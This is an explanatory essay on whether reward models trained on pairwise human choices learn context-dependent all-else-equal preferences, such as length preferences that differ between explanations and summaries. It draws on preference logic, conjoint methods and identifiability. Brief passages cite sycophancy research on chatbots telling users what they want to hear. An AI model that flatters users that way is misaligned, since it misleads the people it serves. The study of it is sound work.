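# Testing whether reward models learn people's all-else-equal preferences

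## All-else-equal preferences and how reward models are trained

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Companies that build language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) train reward models on human choices. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the picked response the higher number. The company then adjusts its chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely.

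Raters' preferences often depend on context. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may prefer the longer of two otherwise similar answers, but the same person may prefer the shorter one when asking for a summary of a report. Both are all-else-equal preferences about length, and they point in opposite directions because the prompts differ. A reward model trained on such choices may learn both preferences, or it may learn a single general preference for longer or shorter text. Telling these outcomes apart requires a precise definition of "all else equal", which logicians and decision theorists had already worked out.

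### Preferences with everything else held equal

A ceteris paribus (Latin for "other things being equal") preference is a preference for one value of an attribute over another when everything else about the options is the same. An attribute is any describable property, such as the shape of a table or the length, correctness or tone of a response. The usual example comes from *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (Hansson, 2001), in which Hansson recalls discussing with his wife what table to buy for their living room and saying, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant this only for pairs of tables that do not differ significantly in height, wood, finish, price and so on, so he could easily still prefer a square table to an ugly, overpriced round one.

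A stronger reading would make every option with the good property at least as good as every option without it. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, show why this fails. Suppose high pay is better than low pay and short hours are better than long hours. On the strong reading, the first preference makes a high-paying job with long hours at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours. The second preference implies the reverse, so the two jobs must tie, and nobody with both preferences can consistently prefer the higher-paying job. Doyle and Wellman also prove that any number of such statements can sort options into at most three grades, with everything between the best and the worst tied. They instead propose comparing two options only when they are equivalent in other respects, and letting the context determine what counts as equivalent.

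### When one preference depends on something else

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, give the definitions in symbols. Split the attributes of an option into two groups, X and Y. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for two settings of X, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two settings of Y, and $\succeq$ for "at least as good as". Then X is preferentially independent of Y if, for every choice of these settings,

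$$x_1y_1 \succeq x_2y_1 \iff x_1y_2 \succeq x_2y_2.$$

X is preferentially independent of Y if, whenever Y is held fixed, a person ranks the values of X in the same order regardless of the value of Y. For example, if length is preferentially independent of tone, a person who prefers the longer of two formal answers also prefers the longer of two casual ones. The definition concerns only order, so length can be preferentially independent of tone even if the person cares a great deal about length in formal answers and hardly at all in casual ones.

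The conditional version adds a further group of attributes, Z, and holds it at a setting $z$:

$$x_1y_1z \succeq x_2y_1z \iff x_1y_2z \succeq x_2y_2z.$$

If this is true for every $z$, then X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z. The order of preference among the X values can depend on $z$ but not on the value of Y. Preferences about length that depend on the kind of prompt have this structure, with the prompt as $z$.

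A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram of such preferences. An arrow runs to each attribute from every attribute that the preference about it depends on (its "parents"), and a table next to each attribute gives the preferred order for every setting of the parents. The smallest example in Boutilier and colleagues is a dinner with two attributes, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup the diner wants white wine rather than red, and with vegetable soup red rather than white. Three comparisons, each changing one thing, then put all four dinners in order:

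1. Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, because white goes with fish soup.
2. Fish soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with red, because the wine is the same and fish soup is better.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with white, because red goes with vegetable soup.

The middle step is a little odd because fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right one, though the diner never said whether soup matters more than wine. This follows because both meals have red wine, and the diner prefers fish soup whatever the wine. In a CP-net, violating a parent's preference is always worse than violating its child's.

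This small network settles everything, which makes it a misleading guide to the general case. Take two attributes with no arrow between them, where $a_1$ is better than $a_2$ and $b_1$ is better than $b_2$. The best option is $a_1b_1$ and the worst is $a_2b_2$, but nothing ranks $a_1b_2$ against $a_2b_1$. Someone who prefers correct answers to incorrect ones and short answers to long ones, all else equal, has not yet expressed any view on a long correct answer against a short incorrect one. (Most people would have a view. It just isn't contained in those two statements.)

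Even with arrows, a network may not settle every comparison. Boutilier and colleagues extend the dinner with a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish but does not want two fish courses, so the preferred soup depends on the main course, with fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish. The preferred wine still depends on the soup. Suppose two dinners both start with vegetable soup, but one has meat with the less suitable white wine and the other has fish with the more suitable red. Two complete rankings satisfy every table in the network but disagree only about this pair.

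A reward model gives every response a number, so it ranks the long correct answer against the short incorrect one even if the raters' all-else-equal preferences don't determine which is better. How it trades length against correctness then depends on other comparisons in the data or on how the model happens to generalise. If each attribute adds a fixed amount to an option's value, the weights determine the trade-offs, but whether people's judgments are additive is an empirical question.

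Conditional preferences can also contradict each other. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every network whose arrows do not form a loop has at least one ranking that satisfies it. A network with a loop may have none. For example, a rater might like lists to be formal and prose to be casual, but prefer prose among formal answers and lists among casual ones. This rater prefers a formal list to a casual list, a casual list to casual prose, casual prose to formal prose, and formal prose to a formal list. No assignment of numbers to these four answers can match all four preferences.

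### All else equal and all else normal

People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean that a rule holds in normal conditions. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, the logicians van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) separate the two senses with a pair of examples. A person who prefers red wine to white, unless eating fish, has a rule for normal meals, with fish as an exception. A person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, with boots held constant, has a stricter preference. It divides the possible situations into those with boots and those without, and compares only situations in the same class. The person must prefer the raincoat in both classes. They might still choose an umbrella with boots over a raincoat without them, which would not count against the preference because the two situations are in different classes.

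The wine preference fails the stricter standard because white wine is preferred when both options include eating fish. Van Benthem and colleagues loosely describe the equality reading as the normality reading stated twice, once for the condition and once for its opposite.

"Raters like longer answers" is usually meant in the normality reading. It can be true of typical prompts and false of summaries, and a reward model that learned it as a universal rule would still look fine on typical prompts. Under the equality reading, a tester must name the condition and check the preference in each class separately. The difficulty is knowing when everything else is equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisonous and the white is not. A tester can check wine for poison, but it is harder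 to isolate length, because two responses of different length nearly always differ in content too.

### From pairs of responses to scores

The standard training recipe is short. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models from human feedback, derives it from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry. Give each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$, and assume that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into scores that can be any number, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the assumption becomes

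$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and its input is the score gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising, averaged over all pairs, the loss

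$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Developers typically train for only one pass over the data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. If a response to one prompt scores 5 and a response to another scores 3, we therefore can't tell from the scores alone which response people would like more.

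The loss also discards how strongly a rater felt. Raters often mark their choice on a graded scale, from slightly better to much better, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these marks to chosen and rejected. Meta kept some of the information for Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences, but dropped this for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at scale. Strength still affects the reward gap through how often raters choose each response. If they choose one response over another 80% of the time, the gap that minimises the loss is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

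Developers use the scores in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot produces N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling generates many responses in the same way and then trains the chatbot further on the winners. (Lambert also describes a version that keeps the top pairs across all prompts. It leans on comparisons between prompts, which the loss never constrains.) Full reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot, written $\pi$, to maximise

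$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the first term is the average score of its responses and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. In every one of these uses, a gap with the wrong sign pushes the chatbot towards the response people like less.

### What developers use in 2026

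Unlike this kind of reward model, a generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment, often against a list of criteria (a rubric), before giving a verdict or a grade. Recent technical reports suggest that such judges have replaced plain scalar models in several prominent systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping scalar reward models. For tasks without an easily checked answer, the model being trained acts as its own judge, using rubrics, and needs only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models (which, in Lambert's terms, learn from labels of correct and incorrect) and generative judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, automatic checks in fields like mathematics and coding, and rubrics as the current sources of reward. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a general shift from Bradley–Terry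 models to judges that write critiques.

Lambert is more reserved, noting that generative judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, though they are cheaper to set up and widely used. Using a generative judge does not remove the problem in any case. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that compares each response with a fixed reference. Its developers train it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above, and add a penalty to stop responses from growing too long. Such a penalty may suit summaries better than explanations, and a rubric that always awards a point for brevity would have the same flaw. Most of the same tests apply to generative judges, since their verdicts on pairs of responses are as easy to collect as a scalar model's scores.

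### What a single number can represent

A single score per response can represent most preferences that change with context, because the score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the response $y$. If people have a consistent ranking of the possible responses to each prompt, we can represent it by numbering those responses from worst to best, with equal numbers for ties, separately for each prompt. Longer responses can therefore score higher under one prompt and lower under another. The score can also represent preferences that depend on another attribute of the response, such as a liking for jokes only in casual answers, because the response is also part of the input.

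However, Lambert lists ways in which human preferences break the assumptions behind a scalar reward: they drift over time, depend on context and framing, combine many dimensions into one, and can be cyclic (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). No scalar reward can represent cyclic preferences among responses to the same prompt, or preferences that depend on something the model never receives, such as who the rater is. If half the raters want long answers to a prompt and half want short ones, the score can only reflect the mixture. Dependence on the prompt doesn't cause this problem, because the model receives the prompt.

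Matching exact percentages is harder than matching a ranking, because the gaps between scores in a Bradley–Terry model add up. If response A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model has to predict that A beats C about 94% of the time. If the true figure is 85%, no set of scores fits all three percentages, although it is still easy to find scores that rank A above B above C.

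So the form of a reward model usually allows it to represent preferences that depend on the prompt. Whether it learns them depends on training, which selects one of the many functions the model could represent.

### Three ways to get it wrong

In an invented example, raters compare pairs of responses that differ, as nearly as possible, only in length. They choose the longer response 80% of the time when the prompt asks for an explanation and 20% of the time when it asks for a summary. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer response should score about 1.39 higher than the shorter one for explanations and about 1.39 lower for summaries.

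A reward model could miss this by ignoring the prompt, so that $r(x,y) = g(y)$, a function of the response alone. A good soup recipe would then score as well in reply to a question about taxes as in reply to a request for a recipe. Such a model might still get the length example right. Summaries are usually recognizable from their text, so the model could identify the task from the responses and score the shorter one higher. Score differences with the correct sign on both kinds of prompt are therefore weak evidence that the model uses the prompt. Swapping the prompt while keeping the two responses the same would reveal the problem, because the difference between their scores would not change.

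A different model might read the prompt perfectly well and still give length a fixed bonus everywhere. Its score would have the form

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\ell(y),$$

where $q$ captures relevance, correctness and everything else about how the response suits the prompt, and $\ell(y)$ is 1 for the longer response in a pair and 0 for the shorter. On matched pairs $q$ cancels, and the single number $b$ has to serve for explanations and summaries alike. What training does to $b$ depends on the mix of prompts. If three quarters of the pairs are explanations, the longer response wins 65% of the time overall, and the best fixed bonus is $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, about 0.62. The model then prefers the longer summary, which raters reject four times out of five. Its picks agree with 65% of the raters' choices, where a model that had learned both preferences would reach 80%.

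The result is harder to spot when there are equal numbers of explanations and summaries. The longer response then wins half the time overall, and the best fixed length bonus is zero. An audit that averages over prompts finds no length bias, even though the model has learned neither preference.

Finally, a model might reward an attribute people do not care about. Suppose that on matched pairs, for every kind of prompt, raters split evenly over whether a response should open with "Certainly". The correct gap is then always zero. The model may still have learned to give these responses a higher score, perhaps because responses that opened with the word in the training data also happened to be more accurate. In this case, the sensible fix is to remove the attribute's effect on the score. Doing the same for length would force both gaps to zero, so the scores would no longer reflect the raters'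 preferences for longer explanations and shorter summaries.

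## Finding out what people prefer when all else is equal

The 80% and 20% in the length example are invented. Before calling a real reward model wrong about summaries, a tester needs real figures from people. The tester can ask people to state their preferences, show them matched pairs (two responses that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute), or collect ordinary choices and estimate the effect of each attribute by regression.

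### Asking people for a rule

Asking people what they prefer takes little effort, and the tester can specify the context in the question, as in "Do you like summaries to be short?" This works only if people know what drives their choices and their words refer to something the tester can find in a response.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset. Its 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much it mattered to them that an AI's responses be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held several conversations. Up to four language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Across 29,347 responses, Chen and colleagues compared the qualities participants said mattered to them with the qualities they rewarded in their scores. The researchers compared responses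 only within the same conversation, so that the prompt and the rater stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues computed a rough measure of each of seven attributes from the text of the responses. People who gave an attribute high priority did not give better scores to responses that had more of it by this measure, but they did give better scores to responses from models that *other* participants perceived as strong on the attribute. So the stated priorities were related to the scores, but apparently did not refer to what the text measures capture. Chen and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that a model people perceive as factual may just be a good model. The survey never asked about length, formatting or refusals, yet these predicted scores at least as well as the text measures of the attributes it did ask about.

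Specific written feedback was more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A tester interested in length should therefore ask about it directly. Asking how much people value helpfulness reveals little, since the average answer in PRISM was 89.6 out of 100.

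Even a sincere, concrete rule usually applies to too many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle that the philosopher von Wright called amplification, which extends the equality reading of "all else equal" to every condition the preference doesn't mention. Nobody who says "I like short answers" has checked every condition. They would probably make an exception for explanations if asked, but the tester has to think of asking about them.

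### Showing people matched pairs

With matched pairs, raters don't have to explain their choices. If two responses differ only in length, those choices measure the raters' preference about length for that prompt. The method's weak point is the assumption that the responses differ in no other way.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of a language model's responses by adding hidden instructions to the prompt. Separate instructions told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations on 1,500 responses. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers also checked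 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The instructions changed the tone as intended, but they also had side effects. Refusals rose from 3.5% of responses to 24% when the model was told to sound cautious. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters found simply worded responses less assertive. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis, which removes the largest of these side effects but not the others.

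Their main finding, that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, raises a harder problem. Crowdworkers also reported factual errors more often in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the authors' own checks found the reverse. So if a tester wrote an assertive response and a cautious one with exactly the same errors, raters would still not see them as equally accurate. Raters who choose the assertive one may like its tone, or they may be mistaken about the facts. A reward model that favours the assertive response predicts the choice correctly either way. Whether it *should* favour that response depends on whether the tester wants to match what raters choose or what they would choose if they knew about the errors. It is best to decide this before collecting data.

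Asking raters to concentrate on one attribute does not solve the problem, because a response's flaws in one attribute still affect how they rate the others. In a separate experiment on 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with the wrong prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. The wrong prompt should not have affected either rating, since the instructions asked raters to judge facts in absolute terms and whether a response contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt.

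The side-by-side format can also exaggerate differences. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compares ratings of two spellings of the same tweet. GPT-4o's formality ratings of the two versions differed by 6.3 when it rated them separately and by 24.6 when it saw them together. The raters were language models, so this is only weak evidence about people, but it suggests that the direction of a matched-pair preference is more trustworthy than its strength, especially if users will normally see one response at a time.

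### Estimating preferences from ordinary choices

Developers already have large collections of human choices, so the most common method is to analyse those. A regression finds the attribute weights that best predict which response raters picked. A weight measures an attribute's true all-else-equal effect only if the regression includes everything else that influences raters and tends to accompany the attribute. A regression with a single weight per attribute also requires the effect to be the same in every context.

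The best-known example concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then fitted

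$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is $1$, $-1$ or $0$ depending on which response, if either, has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices they had held back for testing. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%. No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped.

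Sharma and colleagues describe these as effects with all else equal, and in one sense they are, because each weight allows for the other 22 features. But every weight is the same for every prompt. If raters like agreement when the user is right and dislike it when the user is wrong, the formula can only return a blend of the two. (The features also overlap. Matching the beliefs a user states and matching the beliefs a user implies were so entangled that the authors report only their combined effect.)

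*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the question using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. In HH-RLHF and two other datasets, people chose somewhat more validating responses on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The direction and size of the preference varied with the validity of the claim, the user's openness, the topic and how annotators worked. This is a less serious fault in raters than a general preference for flattery.

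Sharma and colleagues also tested people's preferences directly. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a response that convincingly agrees and one that corrects the user and explains why. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. However, the pairs were not matched, because the agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a preference model and so was probably more polished than the correction.

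A regression with a fixed list of features can only find preferences that someone thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses in each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents its input with a few active features from a longer list. This gave 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair, and a language model described each feature in words. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

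The researchers measured these preferences in seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, formatting such as headings and lists raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Some features helped in one dataset and hurt in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of the features compared. The datasets differ in their prompts, their raters and the models that wrote the responses, so these reversals show that context matters but not which of the differences caused them.

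One result from Movva and colleagues shows how a regression estimate can describe the data correctly but mislead as a general rule. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompt. The estimate would be badly wrong if applied to someone who asks for eco-friendly hotels. The researchers say that their features may not cause people's choices, and that a reward model can learn them anyway.

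### Randomising several attributes at once

Much of the trouble with regression comes from attributes that occur together, as sustainability and irrelevance did. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options, and experimenters break such links by setting each attribute of each option at random. Political scientists use this method to study views on immigration and candidates, and health economists use it to study preferences about treatments.

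The usual result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) traces to a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues. It is the change in an option's chance of being chosen when attribute $j$ goes from a reference value $\ell_0$ to another value $\ell$, averaged over the settings of all the other attributes:

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{a_{-j}} \pi(a_{-j})\,\big[\bar Y(\ell, a_{-j}) - \bar Y(\ell_0, a_{-j})\big].$$

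Here $a_{-j}$ is one setting of the other attributes, $\pi(a_{-j})$ is how often the experiment uses it, and $\bar Y$ is the share of times people choose such an option. With randomisation, the analyst can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one observed choice rate from another.

The AMCE is an average, so it can hide an effect that changes sign between contexts. Suppose adding a joke raises a casual response's chance of winning from 40% to 60% and lowers a formal response's chance from 60% to 40%. If half the responses in the experiment are casual, the AMCE of jokes is zero. If 80% are casual, it is $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 20 = 12$ points, and if 80% are formal, it is $-12$. The raters and their tastes are the same in all three experiments, so the AMCE differs only because the experimenter chose a different $\pi$.

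Averaging over raters causes a similar problem. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that the AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so its sign can differ from the majority's preference. If lists make 60% of raters 5 points more likely to choose a response and the other 40% of raters 20 points less likely, the average effect is $-5$ points, although most raters prefer lists. Raters often disagree like this in real data. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs.

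The solution is to report the effect separately for each condition that might matter. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines a conditional AMCE, which holds some of the other attributes at chosen values and averages over the rest. For the jokes, the conditional AMCE is $+20$ for casual responses and $-20$ for formal ones. The kind of prompt can also be randomised, so the same approach would give separate effects for explanations and summaries.

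Failing to find a difference between contexts is weak evidence that a preference does not depend on context, particularly in a small sample. The job-seeker experiment uses a stricter test. It varies a hiring system's error rate between 10% and 30%, and treats another attribute's effect as stable only if the 90% confidence interval for the change in that effect lies within 5 percentage points of zero.

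Factorial experiments in which people state preferences between actual AI responses seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that conjoint analysis is not yet a default method for many groups that study how people use computers. The work it lists covers topics such as care robots, workplace monitoring and AI interfaces. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) comes closer because it crosses the length of an AI response with its correctness, but it measures whether participants then answered a question correctly, not which response they liked. Participants did best with responses of medium length, and much better when the AI was right. People may well prefer a length that doesn't help them, so we can't infer their preferences from these results.

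Changing a single attribute is also harder in practice for a response than for a hotel. An experimenter can make a hotel "near the beach" by typing the words into a table, but making a response assertive means rewriting it, which brings back all the side effects that Hosking and colleagues found. Randomisation ensures that the *instruction* to be assertive is unrelated to everything else, but not that the instruction changes only assertiveness.

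### Whether a factor has the same weight everywhere

If raters are indifferent between two matched answers that differ only in length, length may still matter to them in other cases. Moral philosophers also use matched pairs to infer that a factor doesn't matter. In 1975, Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin with another who sets out to do so, finds the cousin already drowning, and stands by. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, in euthanasia or anywhere else.

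Kagan (1988) objects in *The additive fallacy* that such arguments rely on a hidden assumption. As Brown (2020) reconstructs the objection in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, one pair of cases can settle all the others only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the total. If factors can affect one another's importance, the difference between killing and letting die might not matter when we compare two murderous cousins, but matter a lot when we compare two doctors. Matched cases do conflict, and Hill discusses pairs in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that suggest killing *is* worse than letting die.

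The same factor can even count in favor of one thing and against another. Brown gives an example based on Kant, in which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but the reverse is true for a vicious person. No fixed value for happiness fits both judgments. Length works the same way in the summary and the explanation. A matched pair therefore measures an attribute's effect against only one background, and extending the result to other backgrounds requires more pairs or an argument that the background doesn't matter.

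Defenders of additive weighing have a good reply, though it doesn't justify the inference. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, agrees that the weight of a reason depends on context, but argues that we can still add the weights once context has fixed them. In one of Tucker's cases, a benefit to Bert alone is worth 10 units and so is a benefit to Ernie alone, but the two together are worth 18 rather than 20. On Tucker's view, addition can still hold here because context can change the weights, for instance to 9 units each when both people benefit.

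Another reply is that apparent exceptions use the wrong factors. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes a bomb with two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, which explodes only if exactly one of two villains reaches their switch. We should panic if one villain gets through, but not if both or neither do. Let each factor be $1$ if that villain gets through and $-1$ otherwise, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let a sum of zero or more mean panic. Staying calm when both get through requires $w_1 + w_2 < 0$, and staying calm when neither does requires $-w_1 - w_2 < 0$. Adding these gives $0 < 0$, so no weights work. But an additivist can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and using that as the factor removes the problem. Similarly, "length" may be the wrong factor for AI responses, and "having about as much detail as the user wanted" may have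 the same weight everywhere.

Brown goes further and argues that additivity, properly defined, puts almost no limits on how we value whole outcomes. Brown lets the parts include combinations of factors, so the values still add up even on Kant's view. The mathematics seems right to me, but because additivity in this sense rules out so little, the defence doesn't help a tester.

If a factor's weight can change with context, or a factor can be a combination like "short and a summary", we can't infer the weight in one matched contrast from the weight in another.

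The practical case for fixed weights is stronger. Twenty-three yes-or-no attributes can combine in more than eight million ways, too many to collect human judgments on all of them. An additive formula needs only 23 numbers, and the one that Sharma and colleagues fitted came within a percentage point of a large preference model's accuracy. This suggests that fixed weights are a good first approximation to most choices in that dataset. An attribute's effect could still reverse in some contexts, because a reversal that affects few pairs barely changes overall accuracy, and the larger model may have missed the same reversals. It is reasonable to start with fixed weights and use the matched pairs to test contexts where someone has a reason to expect a change.

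### Letting raters say that they can't compare

All these methods normally force raters to choose, or at most allow a tie. But a rater may not have decided whether they prefer a long correct answer to a short incorrect one, and a forced choice then records a trade-off the rater hasn't made.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Equally good options match on everything that matters, whereas incomparable options are each better in some respect. Developers often throw away comparisons between incomparable options, although these show where a rater's aims conflict.

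To use the fourth answer, Drago and colleagues replace the single score with one score for each of $d$ objectives. Let $\delta$ be the list of score differences between the two options. Each answer gets a number:

- first better: half the sum of the differences
- second better: minus half that sum
- equally good: a constant $\alpha$
- incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta$, which grows as the differences spread apart

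The probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its number. Suppose there are two objectives, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. An option that is 2 points ahead on both wins outright about 73% of the time. If it is 2 points ahead on one and 2 behind on the other, the rater answers "incomparable" about 82% of the time.

This makes training harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap, so it curves upwards everywhere and has no false low points. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want can have a convex loss with two or more objectives. In the example, "incomparable" is a likely answer for differences of $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, so the loss for that answer is low at both. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, the options are equally good and the loss is high. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than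 at both ends, so this loss isn't convex, and training may settle on a description of the rater that isn't the best available.

The label "incomparable" is also ambiguous. Drago and colleagues distinguish a real conflict between objectives from cases where the request is unclear or the rater is inconsistent, and their model covers only the conflict. A tester would have to ask raters which they meant. Raters should rarely use the label for a matched pair, though, because a single difference leaves little to trade off. If they keep calling a supposedly matched pair incomparable, the two responses probably differ in more ways than the tester intended.

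## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal

Once a tester has established that people want longer explanations and shorter summaries, it is worth checking the training data before testing the reward model. The data may fit a model with a fixed preference for length just as well as one that has learned the conditional preference. If so, the reward model's behaviour on summaries depends on how it happens to generalise, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The conditional preference is then not identifiable from the data. A quantity is identifiable if no rival description would fit unlimited data of that kind equally well.

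### An offset for every prompt

The training loss leaves all the scores for a prompt free to shift by a constant. Written as a function $c(x)$ of the prompt, this offset cancels between any two responses to the same prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley–Terry likelihood is therefore the same with or without the offset, and no amount of within-prompt data can reveal it. (The offset still matters to a developer who keeps the highest-scoring responses across many prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show.)

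The score gap itself is identifiable. If raters choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$, inverting the logistic function gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and unlimited comparisons of the pair reveal $p$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state both halves of this result.

A conditional preference is a difference between two gaps. With $x_E$ for a prompt that asks for an explanation and $x_S$ for one that asks for a summary, the interaction between length and prompt in the running example is

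$$\big[r(x_E,\text{long}) - r(x_E,\text{short})\big] - \big[r(x_S,\text{long}) - r(x_S,\text{short})\big] = 1.39 - (-1.39) \approx 2.77.$$

The offset $c(x_E)$ cancels inside the first bracket and $c(x_S)$ inside the second. We therefore can't tell from ordinary comparisons whether people are happier with explanations than with summaries, but we can tell whether the preference about length reverses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the related point that if the prompt only raised or lowered all scores by the same amount, we could leave it out of the reward model without changing any predicted choice.

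Whether the offset is the only thing left open depends on which pairs raters compare. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if chains of comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, and some set of scores matches the choice rates exactly, those scores are unique up to a single added constant. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant, and the data don't determine how a response in one group ranks against a response in the other.

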